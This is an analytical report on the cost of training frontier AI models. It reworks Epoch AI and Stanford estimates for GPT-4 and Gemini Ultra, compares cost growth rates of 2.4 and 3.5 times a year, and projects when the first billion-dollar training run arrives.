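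cost per installed chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

They estimated the server factor by comparing the price of Nvidia's DGX, a server with eight GPUs, with the price of eight GPUs bought separately. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. They used the average, 1.64, for all other chips. Large clusters more often use the HGX, another type of Nvidia server, but the team found very little information on its price.

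The network factor comes from Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of H100s, in which the network between servers accounts for about 19 percent of the total cost. Multiplying the cost of the rest of the cluster by 1.23 (1 divided by 0.81) therefore gives the total. The team applied this factor to every cluster, though a hardware expert they consulted put the network's share at 10 to 20 percent for clusters of A100s. At 10 percent, the estimated cost of a cluster would be a tenth lower.

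### GPT-4, from $800 million to $40 million

The study's depreciation rate, 28 percent a year, is 0.14 orders of magnitude. Two formulas turn the purchase price into an amortized cost:

value per chip at start of training = cost per installed chip / 10^(0.14 × age in years)

amortized hardware cost = value per chip at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln(10)

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln(10) is 0.32, the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial rate. Depreciation actually slows as the value falls, so the second formula slightly overstates the loss. It gives 32 percent instead of 28 percent for a year-long run, but the difference is negligible for a run of about three months. The study uses this formula because it requires only chip-hours, which could be estimated more often than the number of chips or the length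 of the run.

Epoch AI lists 25,000 A100s for GPT-4 in its database table *Compute-intensive models* and gives a training time of 95 days. The A100 came out on May 14, 2020, and sold for about $15,000 that year. The study allows 90 days for delivery, so the chips would have been available from mid-August 2020. Since OpenAI finished training in August 2022, a 95-day run would have started around mid-May 2022.

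| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per installed chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Acquisition cost | $30,600 × 25,000 | $766 million |
| Age of the chips at the start | August 2020 to May 2022 | 1.75 years |
| Value at the start | $766 million / 10^(0.14 × 1.75) | $436 million |
| Chip-hours | 25,000 × 95 × 24 | 57 million |
| Share of value used up | (95 / 365) × 0.32 | 8.4 percent |
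| Amortized hardware cost | $436 million × 8.4 percent | $36.6 million |
| Electricity | 57 million × 0.6 kWh × $0.08 | $2.7 million |
| Amortized cost | | $39.3 million |

The results round to the published $800 million and $40 million. Most of the twentyfold difference arises because the run was short and used up only a twelfth of the hardware's remaining value. The rest arises because the chips were older and, by this method, had lost 43 percent of their value before training began.

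The electricity cost is the product of the price per kilowatt-hour, the hardware's rated power, the average fraction of that power it draws, the data center's overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the chip-hours. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, or about 730 watts with its share of the rest of the server, if the ratio is the same as the 1.82 that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives for Nvidia's H100 server. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75 percent of their rated power on average and that big companies' data centers add 10 percent. That comes to 0.6 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. US industrial users paid about 8 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2023. Electricity is a small part of the cost for most models, averaging 9 percent of the amortized cost, compared with 44 percent for chips, 29 percent for the rest of the server and 17 percent for the network.

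The evidence about OpenAI's hardware is the weak point of the $40 million estimate for GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the figures of roughly 25,000 chips and 90 to 100 days come from leaked data that SemiAnalysis analyzed. Epoch AI classes its GPT-4 entry as speculative because it relies on such second-hand reports, and its 90 percent interval for the model's compute runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SemiAnalysis's own cost estimate of $63 million is not an independent check on the $40 million, because both rely on the same account of the hardware. They differ mainly in the price of a chip-hour, which is about $1.10 for SemiAnalysis and 70 cents for Cottier and colleagues.

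The cloud-price estimate is higher still. The team looked up the price at the developer's most likely cloud provider about two months before training began. They used the price for a three-year commitment even for short runs, because quotes they requested from providers showed that customers can negotiate well below the list price. This method puts GPT-4's cost at over $78 million, according to Voronoi, which cites Stanford's 2024 *AI Index*, where the cloud-price figures were first published. That is about $1.37 an hour over 57 million chip-hours, almost exactly the three-year price at Microsoft that Patel had cited in 2023.

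### What a TPU costs Google

Google has never sold its TPUs, so they have no purchase price. The team made a low and a high estimate for each version and took the geometric mean, the square root of their product.

The low estimate for a TPU is its manufacturing cost. The study starts from $8,665, the estimated cost of making an H100 and its share of the server, then scales this down to the TPU's performance, adjusts for the date and removes the server's share. This gives about $2,200 for the TPU v4, announced in 2021. The figure omits research and development, and Google's smaller production volumes probably make each chip more expensive. The high estimate, about $12,100, is what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for, including Nvidia's markup. The geometric mean of the two is about $5,200, and for every earlier TPU version it is also a little over $5,000.

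This estimate affects which model ranks as the most expensive. Google's Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4, yet the study puts its cost at only $30 million. In the first version of the paper, Cottier and colleagues call this surprisingly low. They attribute it partly to Google not having paid Nvidia's markup and partly to the age of its chips, which had lost more than half their value in the two years between their announcement and the training run. If they had used only the high estimate, the hardware would have cost 2.3 times as much and Gemini Ultra about $65 million. It would then have replaced GPT-4 as the most expensive model in the data, and a projection from it would have started at a higher cost.

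### How far off a single estimate could be

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" measures the uncertainty in its estimates by choosing a plausible range for every input and running a simulation that draws values from all the ranges at once. For models trained on GPUs, the amortized cost could be 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means between $12 million and $160 million. For models trained on TPUs, it could be 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. Acquisition costs are more certain, from half to double the estimate for GPUs and from 0.2 to 4 times for TPUs, because they don't depend on chip-hours or depreciation. The most important inputs are the price of the chip and the chip-hours, which by the paper's estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

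Developers have published both the hardware use and the cost of very few models. The researchers found two that they could compare with their estimates: BLOOM, which the international research collaboration BigScience released in 2022, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

| | Cost derived from developers' figures | Cloud-price estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
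| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The cost of BLOOM's final training run is estimated indirectly, as 37 percent of the whole project's cost of about €3 million, because the run used 37 percent of the project's energy. For OPT-175B, Meta's engineers noted in their logbook that the cluster cost $2,500 an hour, and they trained the model for 793.5 hours.

The amortized estimate is too low by a third for BLOOM and by nearly two-thirds for OPT-175B. Part of the gap may exist because an hourly rate for a cluster probably covers more than depreciation and electricity. Each run also used only about 2 percent of GPT-4's compute. Still, if the estimate for GPT-4 is too low by the same proportions, the true cost was between $60 million and $110 million.

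### The growth rates

Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the costs for each way of measuring them.

| Cost measure | Growth per year (90% interval) | OOM a year | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | 2.4 times (2.0 to 2.9) | 0.38 | 0.58 | 41 |
| Amortized cost, without TPUs | 3.0 times (2.4 to 3.7) | 0.47 | 0.77 | 22 |
| Cloud-price cost | 2.5 times (2.1 to 3.1) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 36 |

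Amortized and cloud-price costs grew at statistically indistinguishable rates, although the two methods use different prices. This is good evidence that the growth rate does not depend on the depreciation formula. It is weaker evidence about the chip-hour estimates, because both methods use the same ones.

Acquisition costs, estimated for 40 models, grew 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.0. The study's other results suggest slower growth. Amortized cost is roughly the value of the hardware multiplied by the length of the run, and Epoch AI found that runs were getting 1.2 times longer each year. Dividing the 2.4 times annual growth in amortized cost by 1.2 gives growth of only 2.0 times a year for the hardware. The study attributes the discrepancy to the different models in each analysis and describes it as a sign of how sensitive the results are to the sample.

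The first version of the paper covered 45 models and also found growth of 2.4 times a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The revised interval is narrower only because it uses a 90 percent confidence level. At 95 percent, it would be slightly wider than the original.

Leaving out the 19 models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to 3.0 times a year, just above the top of the main interval. The authors found that the change was too large to attribute to chance. The higher rate is based on more reliable price data, because GPUs have been sold on the market, and the remaining models lie closer to the trend line. But it omits much of the work of Google, one of the main developers of frontier models throughout the period. For a projection that starts from GPT-4, which was trained on Nvidia chips, 3.0 seems at least as defensible as 2.4.

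### Changing the assumptions

The authors repeated the analysis with the top 3, 5 and 20 models at each date instead of the top 10, and the growth rate stayed similar. Epoch AI has since narrowed its definition, and now classes a model as frontier in its database only if it was among the top five at release.

They also varied the depreciation rate. At 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, costs fell by 15 percent on average, and at 0.18 they rose by 10 percent. Even at 0.3, which they included as an extreme case, costs rose by only 30 percent. The growth rate did not change significantly in any of these tests. With faster depreciation, the hardware loses more of its value during the run but is worth less when the run begins. For GPT-4, whose chips were 1.75 years old, the hardware cost therefore peaks at $42 million, at a depreciation rate of about 0.25.

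Slower depreciation is more of a problem for the method. If chips kept all their value, the formula would put the hardware cost of a training run at zero, even though the owner could have rented the chips out for a great deal of money. The study's own price data suggest that chips lose value more slowly than the formula assumes. The study lists the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a drop of 17 percent, while under the formula GPT-4's chips lose 43 percent in 1.75 years. The comparison is loose because the listed prices are for new chips, not used ones. But starting from the 2022 price and keeping the rest of the calculation the same would put GPT-4's amortized cost at about $56 million.

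Assumptions about dates had less effect on the cost estimates. Removing the 90-day delivery period and moving the default start of training 15 days later lowered them by 4 percent. Doubling the delivery period to 180 days and starting training 60 days earlier raised them by 10 percent. Neither change affected the growth rate.

Each of these tests applies the same change to every model, so they mostly move the whole trend line up or down. An error that grew or shrank over the years would change the slope. For example, developers have become more secretive about their hardware, so estimates for recent models rely more on leaks and guesswork than those for 2017. These tests can't show whether that has biased the trend.

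### Experiments and staff

The authors estimated development cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

The study based its estimate of the compute for experiments on a handful of cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 used about 14 percent as much compute as the full-sized model, so that project's total was at least 1.14 times the final run. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. BLOOM's smaller models took 63 percent of the project's compute, so the total was about 2.7 times the final run. A report on Meta's AI systems gave a ratio of one part experimentation to two parts training, which makes the total 1.5 times the training compute. From these cases the study derived a median estimate of 2.2 times the final run.

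Staff costs required more guesswork. The researchers counted the contributors listed on each paper. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that each contributor spent 5 to 80 percent of a full-time job on it, with a median of 20 percent. For Gemini Ultra, they set a separate workload for each type of contributor, with a median of about 1 percent for the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors". They estimated annual pay, including equity, taxes and benefits, at $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000. At the medians of 20 percent and $330,000, GPT-4's 284 contributors would amount to about 57 full-time employees costing $19 million a year.

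On these assumptions, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development cost, staff 29 to 49 percent, and electricity 2 to 6 percent. Without equity, the staff share falls to between 19 and 33 percent. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, which the authors consider unusual. Google's use of its own chips kept the hardware cost down, and the authors may have overestimated staff time because the model's paper lists 941 people.

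If the $90 million of hardware cost for GPT-4's whole development was 47 to 64 percent of the total, developing the model cost between $140 million and $190 million. This is far below the half a billion dollars in Edelman's *Report on frontier model training*, which counted the full purchase price of the hardware. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of contributors grew elevenfold and the hardware cost grew more than twentyfold, yet the staff share of the total cost hardly changed. The Epoch AI and Stanford study cautions against extending that pattern to future models on so little data.

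### A billion dollars by 2027

The 2027 date comes from applying the growth rate to GPT-4's estimated cost. The fitted line runs well below that estimate and would reach a billion dollars later.

The paper's first version projected that the largest training run "in 2027" would cost over $1 billion. The revised version projects a cost of about $1 billion "by the start of 2027" for the most expensive publicly announced model. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the projected cost rises from $1.1 billion in January 2027 to $2.7 billion by the end of December, so the first version's wording covers a much wider range of costs.

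Epoch AI's table of costs allows a rough test of whether the highest training cost grows as fast as the average. From AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017 at $600,000, to GPT-4, the highest cost grew 2.2 times a year, slightly slower than the trend but within its interval. That result depends entirely on GPT-4. Growth was only 1.5 times a year up to the previous record, the $5 million GPT-3.5, which was the model behind the first ChatGPT. Within four months, GPT-4 cost eight times as much. Because the highest cost moves in jumps, a projection that starts just after a large jump will tend to give an early date.

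According to the study, the billion-dollar run might come before 2027. Its absolute figures could be too low, and cost estimates based on cloud prices pointed to an earlier date, as did news reports. In one report, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a run in 2024 would cost close to a billion dollars.

Some of the study's stated limitations also suggest that its figures are too low. The estimates leave out the data center building, its staff and maintenance, the purchase of training data, and interest on any loans for the hardware. Other limitations could make the figures either too high or too low. The study relies on public information, which may be biased or incomplete, and future gains in hardware and software efficiency are hard to predict from past data. According to the study, the trend also may not hold for particular kinds of AI, including language models, even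 though the projection starts from a language model.

They still thought growth was unlikely to stall within a few years, after eight years of steady increases. They singled out electricity as the obstacle. The power capacity needed to train frontier models had grown 2.2 times a year, reaching about 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra. At that rate, the run with the largest power demand would need about 400 megawatts at the start of 2027 and a gigawatt sometime in 2028.

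## Projections with faster growth: $140 billion by 2030 and 3.5 times a year

Two months before Cottier and colleagues published their study, Epoch AI gave *Fortune* a steeper projection. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, thought training costs were roughly tripling each year (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). The compute needed for the most capable models was growing fourfold a year while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3, so costs were growing about 3.1 times a year (4 ÷ 1.3). At that rate, the median line in Epoch AI's chart reached $140 billion by 2030.

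The chart showed the hardware cost of training the most expensive models, excluding researchers' salaries. "Hardware cost" could mean amortized or acquisition cost, but only amortized cost fits the numbers. GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million, growing 3.1 times a year from March 2023, reaches $140 billion in June 2030. Its acquisition cost of $800 million would reach that figure in late 2027 at the same rate.

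At 2.4 times a year, the same $40 million would grow to $23 billion by June 2030, about a sixth of the $140 billion projection. Sevilla called the median line behind the higher figure "a naive extrapolation based on historical data, rather than an all-things-considered forecast." The range around that line was very wide, partly because so little is public about the cost of models like GPT-4 and partly because any error in the growth rate compounds every year.

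### When the line passes US GDP

Lennart Heim had worked with Sevilla on the compute trends. In 2023, Meyer reports, he used the same kind of extrapolation to warn that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s.

The tripling line is consistent with this. US GDP in 2021 was about $23.3 trillion, or 166 times $140 billion. Costs that grow 3.1 times a year increase that much in four and a half years, so the line passes GDP around the start of 2035. The naive projection in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* reaches 1 percent of GDP in 2032 and, if extended, would reach all of it in 2036. Even at 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's cost, costs would reach GDP by 2038.

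These growth rates differ widely but all lead to a date in the 2030s, so the comparison is little help in choosing between them, though it does show that none can continue for long. Heim expected the limits to appear well before a run cost as much as the whole economy, and told *Fortune* that a model would have to be "quite good" to justify spending even 1 percent of GDP on it. Costs that triple every year would reach 1 percent of GDP in late 2030, and costs that grow 2.4 times a year would reach it in early 2033.

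A high starting cost can raise a projection much as fast growth does. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* uses growth of 2.4 to 2.6 times a year, but projects a cost of $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which it calls implausible. The article uses data from Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. Bruegel (2024) puts the cost of a frontier model at nearly $200 million in 2024, about five times Cottier and colleagues' amortized cost for GPT-4. At 2.6 times a year, $200 million would grow to about $62 billion in six years.

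### From 5 times the compute to 3.5 times the cost

Epoch AI now reports even faster growth than Sevilla did in 2024. On its dashboard of AI trends, updated on November 5, 2026, it estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI doesn't show how it derived this rate, but dividing the dashboard's compute growth of 5 times a year by its price-performance growth of 1.49 times a year gives 3.4. The compute estimate has a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which, with the same price-performance growth, implies that costs grow between 2.7 and 4.0 times a year.

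The calculation also combines a compute trend that starts in 2020 with a price trend that starts in 2023. The different start dates matter because chips don't improve steadily. Epoch AI found that price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, came to account for most new spending. While price-performance was flat, costs should have risen about as fast as compute. Developers also train on chips they bought earlier, so a new generation lowers training costs only after a delay.

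These details matter less over several years. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the pace of AI scaling, uses an older Epoch AI estimate that price-performance grows 1.39 times a year. Dividing 5 by 1.39 gives 3.6.

### Why Epoch AI publishes both 2.4 and 3.5

The rate of 2.4 times a year comes from a line fitted to the estimated costs of individual models, while 3.5 is close to what the compute trend implies. The samples also differ. The 2024 study's top ten includes models that recognize images or play games, while Epoch AI's compute trend covers only language models, counts the top five, and begins in 2020.

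Epoch AI's table of model costs makes it possible to test the effect of the field and the starting date separately. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the table's rounded costs, for models published through 2023, gives these growth rates:

| Models included | Number | Cost growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, from 2016 | 51 | 2.4 times |
| Language models, from 2016 | 36 | 3.1 times |
| Language models, from 2020 | 25 | 4.1 times |
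| Language models, from 2020, without LUKE | 24 | 3.5 times |

The first row matches the published rate of 2.4. Removing the models that don't process language raises the rate to 3.1, largely because some early game-playing systems were very expensive for their time. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost about $4 million in December 2019, and no model in the table clearly exceeded that until GPT-3.5 almost three years later. Including OpenAI Five lowers the estimated growth rate, as including AlphaGo Zero did in the 2023 study.

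Starting in 2020 raises the growth rate further, to 4.1 times a year, but this estimate is sensitive to one model. Leaving out LUKE, a small language model from October 2020 that cost about $4,000 to train, lowers the rate to 3.5. The 90 percent interval for all 25 models is 2.7 to 6.1 times a year, which overlaps slightly with the 2024 study's interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Adding the table's eight newer language models, the latest from July 2025, changes the rate only slightly, to 4.0 times a year, or 3.7 without LUKE.

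The choice of models and dates can therefore explain most of the gap between 2.4 and 3.5. Cottier and colleagues used price-performance growth of 1.38 times a year. The dashboard's 1.49 implies that chips are getting cheaper more quickly, which should make costs grow more slowly rather than faster.

The treatment of Google's TPUs probably also contributes to the difference. The 2024 study priced them separately and found growth of 3.0 times a year when it left them out. Dividing compute growth by an average price-performance trend doesn't account for how cheaply Google got the chips for a particular model. But TPUs can't fully explain the difference, because 11 of the 25 language models in the table came from Google or DeepMind, and costs in that group still grew at least as fast as the dashboard's 3.5 times a year.

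There is a good case for using the language-model rate to project the cost of the most expensive run, since language models now dominate the top of the table. But that rate is based on a shorter period that includes the jump to GPT-4, and hardware data for the years after GPT-4 suggest a somewhat lower one. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 A100s used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The essay estimates that total computing speed grows about 160 times in those four years, or 3.55 times a year. This is growth in speed, whereas Epoch AI's similar figure of 3.5 is growth in cost. Dividing 3.55 by 1.39 gives growth of 2.6 times a year in the cost of the hardware. If training runs also kept getting 1.2 times longer each year, as they did in the data behind the 2024 study, amortized cost would grow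 about 3.1 times a year.

### How far the fast trend could run

A $140 billion training run is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projections of cluster and run sizes in 2030. *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, if current trends continue, training clusters will cost over $100 billion and be able to support runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP. The $100 billion is the cost of acquiring the cluster, and a three-month run would use up only about $8 billion of it. A $140 billion run would need a cluster worth well over a trillion dollars.

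The compute figures also imply slower growth. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 4,800 times as much compute as GPT-4's. If a model of that size came out at the start of 2030, compute would have grown 3.5 times a year since GPT-4, rather than 5. Dividing that rate by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 2.3 times a year.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined the physical limits on training runs, looking at planned chip packaging plants, new power stations and ways to spread training across several data centers. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. If training compute grew 5 times a year from GPT-4, it would pass 10³⁰ FLOP around the end of 2029, five times the size Epoch AI judged likely to be feasible. Either growth would have to slow or developers would have to overcome some of those limits sooner than expected.

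Construction time is another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning computing capacity and having it. OpenAI's stock of compute is probably worth more than $15 billion and has grown about 2.2 times a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. Epoch AI applies this argument mainly to a company's total stock of compute. Single runs can still grow faster for a while if the company devotes a larger share of its chips to them.

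### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank's research institute estimated the hardware needed for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, which it assumed would be enough to train artificial general intelligence. *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a news report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), gives the main assumptions. Completing the run in four months would take about 7.8 million of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power. The hardware would cost about $900 billion, or $115,000 per chip including supporting hardware.

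The $900 billion is an acquisition cost, so it isn't comparable with the $140 billion that Epoch AI projected in 2024. Under the 2024 study's depreciation formula, the hardware would lose about 11 percent of its value, or $96 billion, in four months. The bank estimates that if technical progress and cost reductions continue, the hardware could cost $200 billion by 2030 and a single run about $20 billion. The fall from $900 billion to $200 billion is in line with Epoch AI's price-performance trend, since at 1.49 times a year, a 4.5-fold improvement would take until the middle of 2030.

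The bank's estimate for today's chips is much harder to reconcile with past costs. It requires each chip to sustain about 12 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 100 times the rate of an A100 at 40 percent utilization. The estimate probably assumes much shorter number formats than developers used for GPT-4, and it is too low if developers can't train reliably with such formats.

If a $20 billion run of 10³⁰ FLOP took place at the start of 2030, training compute would have grown about 4.9 times a year since GPT-4, while cost grew 2.5 times a year. A dollar would have to buy roughly twice as much training compute each year as the year before, compared with the 1.49 times a year that Epoch AI measures for AI chips.

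## How the date moves with the growth rate and the starting cost

Raising the growth rate from 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, Epoch AI's newer figure, brings the first billion-dollar run forward by only 13 months if the starting cost stays the same. At the 2.4 rate, doubling the estimate of GPT-4's cost brings the run forward by nine and a half months, and that estimate could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

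The table gives the crossing date for each combination of growth rate and starting cost. These dates were calculated for this report using the crossing-date formula and were not published in the studies.

| Starting point | Starting cost | Growth per year | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $40 million | 2.4 times | November 2026 |
| Same, low end of growth interval | $40 million | 2.0 times | November 2027 |
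| Same, high end of growth interval | $40 million | 2.9 times | March 2026 |
| Same, growth without TPUs | $40 million | 3.0 times | February 2026 |
| Same, Epoch AI's 2026 rate | $40 million | 3.5 times | October 2025 |
| GPT-4, low end of error range | $12 million | 2.4 times | April 2028 |
| GPT-4, SemiAnalysis's estimate | $63 million | 2.4 times | May 2026 |
| GPT-4, near the cloud-price figure | $80 million | 2.4 times | February 2026 |
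| GPT-4, Altman's minimum | $100 million | 2.4 times | October 2025 |
| GPT-4, high end of error range | $160 million | 2.4 times | April 2025 |
| GPT-4, whole development | $140 million to $190 million | 2.4 times | February to June 2025 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | $30 million | 2.4 times | December 2027 |
| Fitted line, March 2023 | $2 million | 2.4 times | Spring 2030 |
| Cottier 2023, naive route from June 2022 | $3.27 million | 3.1 times | July 2027 |
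| Cottier 2023, large-scale rate from June 2022 | $3.27 million | 1.6 times | December 2034 |
| Cottier 2023, own view, from January 2025 | $200 million | 2.0 times | May 2027 |
| Cottier 2023, adjusted route from January 2025 | $380 million | 1.6 times | February 2027 |
| Epoch AI's line to $140 billion by 2030 | | 3.1 times | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| Lohn and Musser, end of 2021 | $450 million | 10 times | May 2022 |

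The dates in the table are less precise than they look. GPT-4's $40 million cost is rounded from a figure that could be between $35 million and $45 million. That uncertainty alone means the first date could fall anywhere from late September 2026 to mid-January 2027.

The $140 billion line has a one-year range because Meyer gives its endpoint only as "by 2030", which could mean the start or end of that year. Extending the line backward at a growth rate of 3.1 times a year puts the most expensive model of March 2023 at $64 million if the endpoint is the start of 2030, and $21 million if it is the end. GPT-4's $40 million is between these two figures.

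### Growth rate and starting cost

Each further increase in the growth rate brings the date forward by less. The steps from 2.0 to 2.4, from 2.4 to 2.9 and from 2.9 to 3.5 are each an increase of about a fifth, but they save almost twelve months, eight months and five months respectively. This happens because the wait is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the growth rate. The study's interval of 2.0 to 2.9 is therefore lopsided when expressed in dates. Compared with growth of 2.4, growth of 2.0 delays the crossing by almost a year, while growth of 2.9 brings it forward by eight months.

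Unlike increases in the growth rate, each doubling of the starting cost brings the date forward by the same amount. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, that amount is nine and a half months, whether the starting cost doubles from $40 million to $80 million or from $80 million to $160 million. The amount depends only on the growth rate, and is a full year at 2.0 times a year and six and a half months at 3.5 times.

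Within the errors that Cottier and colleagues consider likely, the starting cost affects the crossing date more than the growth rate does. Their range for the cost of a model trained on GPUs, 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, spreads the date over three years, from April 2025 to April 2028. Their interval for the growth rate spreads it over about 19 months.

They give no interval for the date itself. A rough one follows from assuming that the errors in the growth rate and the starting cost are independent and each roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. The middle 90 percent of crossing dates then runs from about spring 2025 to autumn 2028, only slightly wider than the range from the starting cost alone. This interval leaves out the possibility that the trend breaks, or that the cost gap between the most expensive model and the others widens or narrows.

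If the growth rate is right, November 2026 is more likely to be too late than too early, because the $40 million starting cost is probably too low. Other estimates of GPT-4's cost, based on 2022 chip prices, SemiAnalysis's figures, cloud prices and comparisons with BLOOM and OPT-175B, run from $56 million to $110 million. Meyer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at "more than" $100 million. These figures don't all measure the same thing, and Altman may have been counting experiments as well as the final run. But all of them are above $40 million, and at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year they put the first billion-dollar run between autumn 2025 and mid-2026.

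A projection should also take its growth rate and starting cost from the same cost measure. In the 2024 study, cloud-price costs grew 2.5 times a year, compared with 2.4 for amortized costs. Starting from GPT-4's cloud-price cost of $78 million, the first billion-dollar run at cloud prices would come in late December 2025, about eleven months before the amortized cost reaches a billion dollars.

### Why agreement on 2027 is weak confirmation

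Three of the 2023 projections cross a billion dollars in 2027, and the 2024 study puts the crossing at about the start of that year. These similar dates don't necessarily mean that the four analyses confirm one another.

The two main routes in Epoch AI's 2023 report place the first billion-dollar run only five months apart because their cost projections cross near a billion dollars. At the start of 2025, the most expensive run costs about $60 million on the naive route and $380 million on the adjusted route. The naive projection then grows almost twice as fast each year, and the two meet at the end of 2027 at about $1.4 billion. The dates are further apart for a $10 billion run, which the naive route places in mid-2029 and the adjusted route in early 2032.

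The naive route got close to the 2024 study's date because its starting cost was too low and its growth rate was higher than the later estimate. These differences largely canceled out, so the two dates do little to support each other. Combining the naive route's starting cost, which is a twelfth of the later estimate for GPT-4, with the 2024 study's growth rate moves the crossing to January 2029. Combining GPT-4's cost with the naive route's growth rate moves it to January 2026.

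These routes also have very wide ranges. The 90 percent interval for the adjusted route's starting cost is $55 million to $1.5 billion. If the cost was $1.5 billion, the billion-dollar run had already happened by the start of 2025. If it was $55 million and growth is unchanged, the run would happen in the spring of 2031. The studies are not independent either, because Cottier led both and both draw their compute estimates from the database that became Epoch AI's.

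Other projections from the same period don't give 2027. Cotra's 2020 forecast used $1 billion as its best guess for the cost of the most expensive run at the start of 2025, so its crossing date is an assumption rather than a result. Lohn and Musser's trend line passes $1 billion in the spring of 2022. They told Cottier by email that they had meant to show that the growth was unsustainable, not to estimate the highest cost in 2021 accurately.

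At the other extreme, Minerva's cost doesn't reach a billion dollars until December 2034 if it grows at Cottier's rate for large-scale systems, 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Cottier rounded this rate down from 0.25 because the sample was small and the interval wide. At 0.25, the cost reaches a billion dollars in mid-2032, two and a half years sooner. Rounding matters this much only when growth is slow and the target is far away. Rounding the 2024 study's rate to the nearest hundredth of an order of magnitude moves its date by a few weeks at most.

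### Starting from a model or from the line

Among the dates that assume costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the choice of starting point makes the largest difference. A line fitted to the 51 models in Epoch AI's table that were published through 2023 gives a cost of about $2 million in March 2023. GPT-4 cost 20 times as much. Starting from the line, costs reach a billion dollars in the spring of 2030, almost three and a half years later than if they start from GPT-4.

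The later date is when a typical frontier model would cost a billion dollars to train. A projection of the first billion-dollar run should start from GPT-4's cost, provided that the most expensive model stays about as far above the trend line as GPT-4 was.

We can check that condition with the five models in the same table that set a cost record before 2024. The next table shows how far each model's cost was above the fitted line, and when a projection from that cost would reach a billion dollars at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. The costs are rounded to one digit, so the dates are accurate to within a few months.

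| Record holder | Published | Cost | Multiple of the fitted line | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | $200,000 | 32 | June 2026 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | $600,000 | 37 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | $4 million | 37 | April 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | $5 million | 3 | December 2028 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 20 | November 2026 |

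Projecting from the costs of four of the five record holders, including Google's translation system GNMT, puts the first billion-dollar run in 2026. This supports the 2024 projection better than the agreement among the 2023 routes does, because it uses separate models spread over more than six years, with costs that differ by a factor of 200. However, nobody could have run this test in 2016, because the growth rate comes from the whole period. The first three record holders also helped determine the line they are compared with.

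GPT-3.5 is the exception, because the highest training cost had barely risen since OpenAI Five while the trend line kept rising. A projection made in February 2023, using the same growth rate and the most expensive model then public, would have put the first billion-dollar run at the end of 2028. Using GPT-4 a month later would have moved that date two years earlier.

Starting from a newer model can also make the projected date later. Gemini Ultra came out nine months after GPT-4 at an estimated cost of $30 million, and a projection from it reaches $1 billion in December 2027. Under the high estimate for TPU prices, it cost $65 million and the date is January 2027, still two months later than the date projected from GPT-4. A cost of $65 million would have been a new record, but it was slightly below the $76 million that the projection from GPT-4 had reached by December 2023.

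### Release dates, inflation and experiments

Starting the projection from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022, instead of from its release, moves the crossing seven months earlier, to April 2026. As long as both ends of the projection use the same kind of date, the only difference is that it forecasts the end of the training run instead of the model's release.

The two kinds of date are easy to confuse because GPT-4's delay was unusually long. Where Cottier and colleagues don't know when a model's training ended, they assume it ended 60 days before publication. On that assumption, a model whose billion-dollar training run ended in April 2026 would be released in June, five months before the date projected from GPT-4's release. Developers have no fixed schedule for testing a model before release, so the release date is uncertain by at least a few months even if the cost trend holds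 exactly.

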